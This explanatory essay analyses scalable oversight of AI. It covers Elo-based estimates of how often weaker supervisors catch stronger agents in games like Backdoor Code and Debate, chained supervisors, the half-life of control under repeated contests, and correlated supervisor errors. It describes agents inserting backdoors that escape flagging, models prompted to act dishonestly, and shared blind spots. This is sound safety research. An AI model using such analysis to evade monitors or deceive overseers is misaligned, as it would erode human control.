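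Extrapolating a rating can be fairly accurate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted the Elo ratings of agents trained for two video-game environments, then predicted the ratings of agents trained with ten times as much computing power. The predicted win rates were off by about 6%, too high in one environment and too low in the other. In an even match, an error of six percentage points corresponds to roughly 40 rating points. But those agents came from one training method and played the game they had trained on, so the prediction did not require inferring performance in a particular role from general ability.

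A general rating doesn't always predict results in a particular type of game. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten language models on 18 competitive games and then refitted the ratings for each type of game. On normal-form games, in which players choose their moves at the same time, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion version came last, 166 points below it. In games with five or six players, the models ranked close to their overall order. A general rating may therefore predict performance in Mafia quite well but be misleading for a contest between two models.

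In Debate, a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, so the 51.7% estimate, though the highest of the four, is 3.4% of the way from guessing to perfect judgement. According to Engels and colleagues, players who act at random almost never win the other three games, so the success rates of about 10% in those games could reflect more real supervision than Debate's 51.7% does.

In Backdoor Code, the supervisor often won by default because the agent failed to produce a program that met the technical conditions. Stronger models met them more often, which accounts for the steep line. Among programs that met the conditions, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape being flagged. The agent's task rating thus mostly measures programming skill, and default wins should become rarer as models get better at programming. The game, as Engels and colleagues describe it, also contains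 no innocent programs, so a supervisor could win every round by flagging everything, whereas a deployed supervisor has to let good work through.

The researchers told models to play an adversary because they could not retrain commercial models to be one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), which also used prompts to simulate dishonesty, notes that such results hold only if current models can act out misaligned behaviour reasonably well. An agent with its own aims might try harder than one playing a part, or behave in ways the prompts didn't call for.

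Letting agents choose how to behave creates the opposite problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a judge that accepts whatever the agent claims. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without providing any supervision. They propose measuring how much better an agent scores with the judge when it argues for the truth than for a falsehood. Engels and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning the debaters opposing sides.

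### Tests with later models

Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, with models as small as a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Nobody appears to have repeated Mafia, Backdoor Code or Wargames with 2026 models and refitted the ratings, though Debate has had more attention than those three games.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another agreed or disagreed with it. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. The paper scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

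| Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Judge's gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |

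Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Neither the judge's own ability nor the size of the gap separated the pairs that gained from those that did not.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which judges answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the Elo scale, the gap between the two AI judges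 grew from about 6 points to about 160, although the same model debated for both.

These results make it doubtful that a single line relating general rating to judging skill would fit current models well. They neither confirm nor refute the 51.7%, because both studies used different questions and neither fitted success to a rating gap.

A supervisor may also detect a problem without preventing it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) simulated used-car sales, 100 for each combination of models, in which the seller knew of a fault and a small monitor could warn the buyer. The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal after a warning. Counting warnings as successes would therefore give a higher success rate than counting fair outcomes.

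### Chains of supervisors

The multi-step procedure behind the four estimates works like a ladder. A trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, developers trust the stronger model and use it to supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Their formula uses two gaps between the first supervisor and the target, which is the strongest agent in the chain:

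- Dg is the target's general rating minus the first supervisor's general rating.
- Dd is the target's task rating as an agent minus the first supervisor's task rating as a supervisor.

If the game favours supervisors, Dd can be negative even when Dg is large. In the simplest case, each general point adds one task point in either role. The formula then follows in five steps.

1. Divide the general gap into n equal steps, so that each agent is Dg/n general points above its supervisor.
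2. Put the first supervisor's task rating at zero, which puts the target's at Dd. An agent with the same general rating as the first supervisor is Dg points below the target, so its task rating is Dd − Dg.
3. The agent in the first contest is Dg/n points stronger than that. The task gap it presents to its supervisor is Dd − Dg + Dg/n.
4. Each later step raises both ratings by Dg/n, so this gap is the same at every step.
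5. All n steps must succeed. If they are independent, their chances multiply.

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is therefore

p(n) = (1 + 10^((Dd − Dg + Dg/n)/400))^(−n)

The difference Dd − Dg is the advantage the agent gets from its role when both models have equal general ability. More steps shrink the remaining term, Dg/n, but also create more chances to fail.

Suppose the target is 800 points stronger than the supervisor in general and 400 points stronger at the task. Facing it directly, the supervisor succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, each contest is even, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. With four steps, each supervisor is 200 points ahead of its agent and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of the time. Beyond four steps, the chain's success rate falls because adding contests lowers it more than narrowing the gaps raises it.

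When the slopes differ, the steps are no longer equally hard. If supervisors gain more from general ability than agents do, as in Mafia, the later steps are easier than the earlier ones. If agents gain nothing from it, which is nearly the case in Debate and Wargames, a chain is useless because the agent in the first step is already as hard to supervise as the target.

The formula also assumes that an agent that has passed supervision is trustworthy and will supervise as well as its rating implies. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and warn that in real chains one step may affect the next.

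### The same chains on the normal curve

Engels and colleagues used the logistic curve throughout. To use the normal curve instead, replace each step's chance with Φ(−gap/283), where the gap is again Dd − Dg + Dg/n, and multiply as before. For the chain with Dg at 800 and Dd at 400, the two curves give almost the same results.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chain succeeds, logistic curve | Chain succeeds, normal curve |
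|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | −133 | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | −200 | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| 5 | −240 | 32.6% | 33.2% |
| 8 | −300 | 27.0% | 28.7% |

A negative gap means the supervisor is the favourite. Every contest in this chain has a gap of 400 points or less, where the curves nearly coincide. The same is probably true of the four published estimates, since success rates of 10% to 50% are not far into the tail. For those estimates, the extrapolated slopes are a much bigger source of error than the choice of curve.

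The next case strongly favours supervisors, with Dg still at 800 but Dd at −400. The target is far more capable in general, but the first supervisor is 400 points better at supervising than the target is at evading supervision. The chain nearly always succeeds, so the table gives its chance of failure.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chain fails, logistic curve | Chain fails, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
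| 1 | −400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 2 | −800 | 1.97% | 0.47% |
| 3 | −933 | 1.38% | 0.15% |
| 5 | −1,040 | 1.25% | 0.059% |
| 8 | −1,100 | 1.41% | 0.040% |
| 12 | −1,133 | 1.74% | 0.037% |

For the same ratings, the lowest failure rate is 1.25% on the logistic curve, with five steps, and 0.037% on the normal curve, with twelve, a 34-fold difference. A developer who assumed the normal curve would build twelve steps, but if the logistic curve were true, that chain would fail more often than a five-step chain.

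A chain can be very safe only if each step is even safer, and such steps lie in the tail. Engels and colleagues derive that, on the logistic curve when failures are rare, the best number of steps, n, is Dg × ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points of general gap. For 800 points, n is 4.6. The chain's failure rate is then about 2.7 × n × 10^((Dd − Dg)/400). The last factor is the chance of failure between models of equal general ability, here 0.1%, so the best chain fails about twelve times as often as a single contest between such models.

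Engels and colleagues mention the American nuclear regulator's standard of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. To hold a chain's failure rate to 1 in 10,000 across the same 800 general points, supervisors would need a lead of about 2,040 task points over agents of equal general ability on the logistic curve, or about 1,285 on the normal curve.

Lapses by the supervisor limit the gain from adding steps. Suppose each supervisor fails one contest in 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crash or an unreadable verdict, and agents lapse equally often. On the normal curve, the lowest failure rate rises from 0.037% to 0.44%, and the chain that achieves it shortens from twelve steps to three. On the logistic curve, the rate rises proportionally less, from 1.25% to 1.65%.

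### When a heavy tail helps the supervisor

At a gap of 800 points, the logistic curve predicts about four times as many upsets, where the weaker side wins, as the normal curve. It therefore gives a higher success rate for a supervisor 800 task points weaker than the agent, and a lower one for a supervisor 800 points stronger.

The cautious choice of curve therefore depends on the supervisor's strength. It is the normal curve when the aim is to avoid overrating a weak supervisor, and the logistic curve with a floor when the supervisor is strong.

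The tail also affects whether a weak supervisor should use a chain at all. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best when Dd equals Dg, which means that neither role has an advantage between models of equal general ability. Their proof depends on the logistic curve. With both gaps at 800 points:

| Steps | Chain succeeds, logistic curve | Chain succeeds, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
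| 1 | 0.99% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 0.33% |

On the logistic curve, the supervisor is most likely to succeed by attempting the whole gap at once. On the normal curve, such a large upset is so rare that two 400-point upsets in a row are more likely. The supervisor fails more than 99% of the time on either curve, so in practice it is better to find a game that favours supervisors.

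### Repeated contests

A deployed supervisor faces its agent again and again. If each contest has a chance p of failure and the contests are independent,

chance of at least one failure in N contests = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A small chance of failure at each step adds up quickly. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, a process that gets each step right 99% of the time is more likely than not to have made a mistake after 69 steps.

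Engels and colleagues consider the case in which a single failure means permanent loss of control. If contests take place at intervals of τ, the chance of still having control after a time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The *half-life* is the time at which this chance reaches one half:

half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the half-life is about 0.69 × τ/p, so it doubles if the failure rate halves or if contests happen half as often.

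This example treats each complete run of the chain with Dd at −400 as one contest. At the logistic curve's best failure rate of 1.25%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 71%, and the half-life is 55 runs. At the normal curve's 0.037%, the chance is 3.6% and the half-life is about 1,880 runs. With one run a week, these half-lives are about a year and 36 years.

A later check can catch many of the errors that an earlier one missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this using the probabilities, at each step, that an error enters, that an existing error is corrected, and that it causes a failure. Suppose an error enters at 3% of steps and each uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing a failure at each later step. Without correction, the first failure comes after about 53 steps on average. If each uncorrected error also has a 50% chance of being corrected per step,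 the average rises to about 387 steps. A supervisor that misses errors at first but keeps rechecking can therefore go longer without a failure than one that misses fewer but never rechecks.

### Failures that come together

Contests between the same two models are rarely independent. However they depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure is no smaller than the largest individual chance of failure and no larger than the sum of them all. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this rule to systems built from several components. For ten contests that each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is between 1% and 10%. If the contests were independent, it would be 9.6%. If failures tend to occur together, it is lower, but a first failure makes others much more likely.

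The same limits apply to the steps of a chain. In the four-step chain that has an estimated success rate of 33%, each step fails 24% of the time. The chain's true success rate could be anywhere from 4%, if the failures never coincided, to 76%, if they always did. For this chain, the independence assumption matters far more than the choice of curve.

Uncertainty about which curve is right makes failures cluster, just as an error in the rating gap does. Suppose an analyst thinks the logistic and normal curves are equally likely for the supervisor-favoured chain. The average failure rate is then 0.64%. Treating 1,000 runs as independent at that rate gives a 99.8% chance of at least one failure. The correct chance is 65%, the average of almost 100% under the logistic curve and 31% under the normal curve. A long record without failures would shift the analyst's belief towards the normal curve,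 provided the agent had been trying to win throughout.

When several supervisors check the same work, shared failures make the system less safe. If two supervisors each miss 10% of flaws independently, 1% of flaws get past both. If the second misses half of the flaws the first misses, 5% get past both. Language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer, or have the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Adding a second supervisor from the same family may therefore reduce missed flaws much less than multiplying the two miss rates implies.

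A supervisor can also share blind spots with the agent it supervises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a test for this in software. Testers measure how often the supervisor misses flaws the agent produced and how often it misses flaws from other sources. They also include flawless programs to reveal false alarms. They should test each kind of flaw separately, because the blind spots may overlap a lot for one kind and not at all for another.

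Suppose an agent produces a flaw in 2% of its programs, and the supervisor misses 20% of the agent's flaws but only 5% of flaws from other sources. Then one program in 250 gets through with a flaw, and the half-life is about 170 programs. Using the 5% miss rate would wrongly give one in 1,000 and a half-life of about 690.
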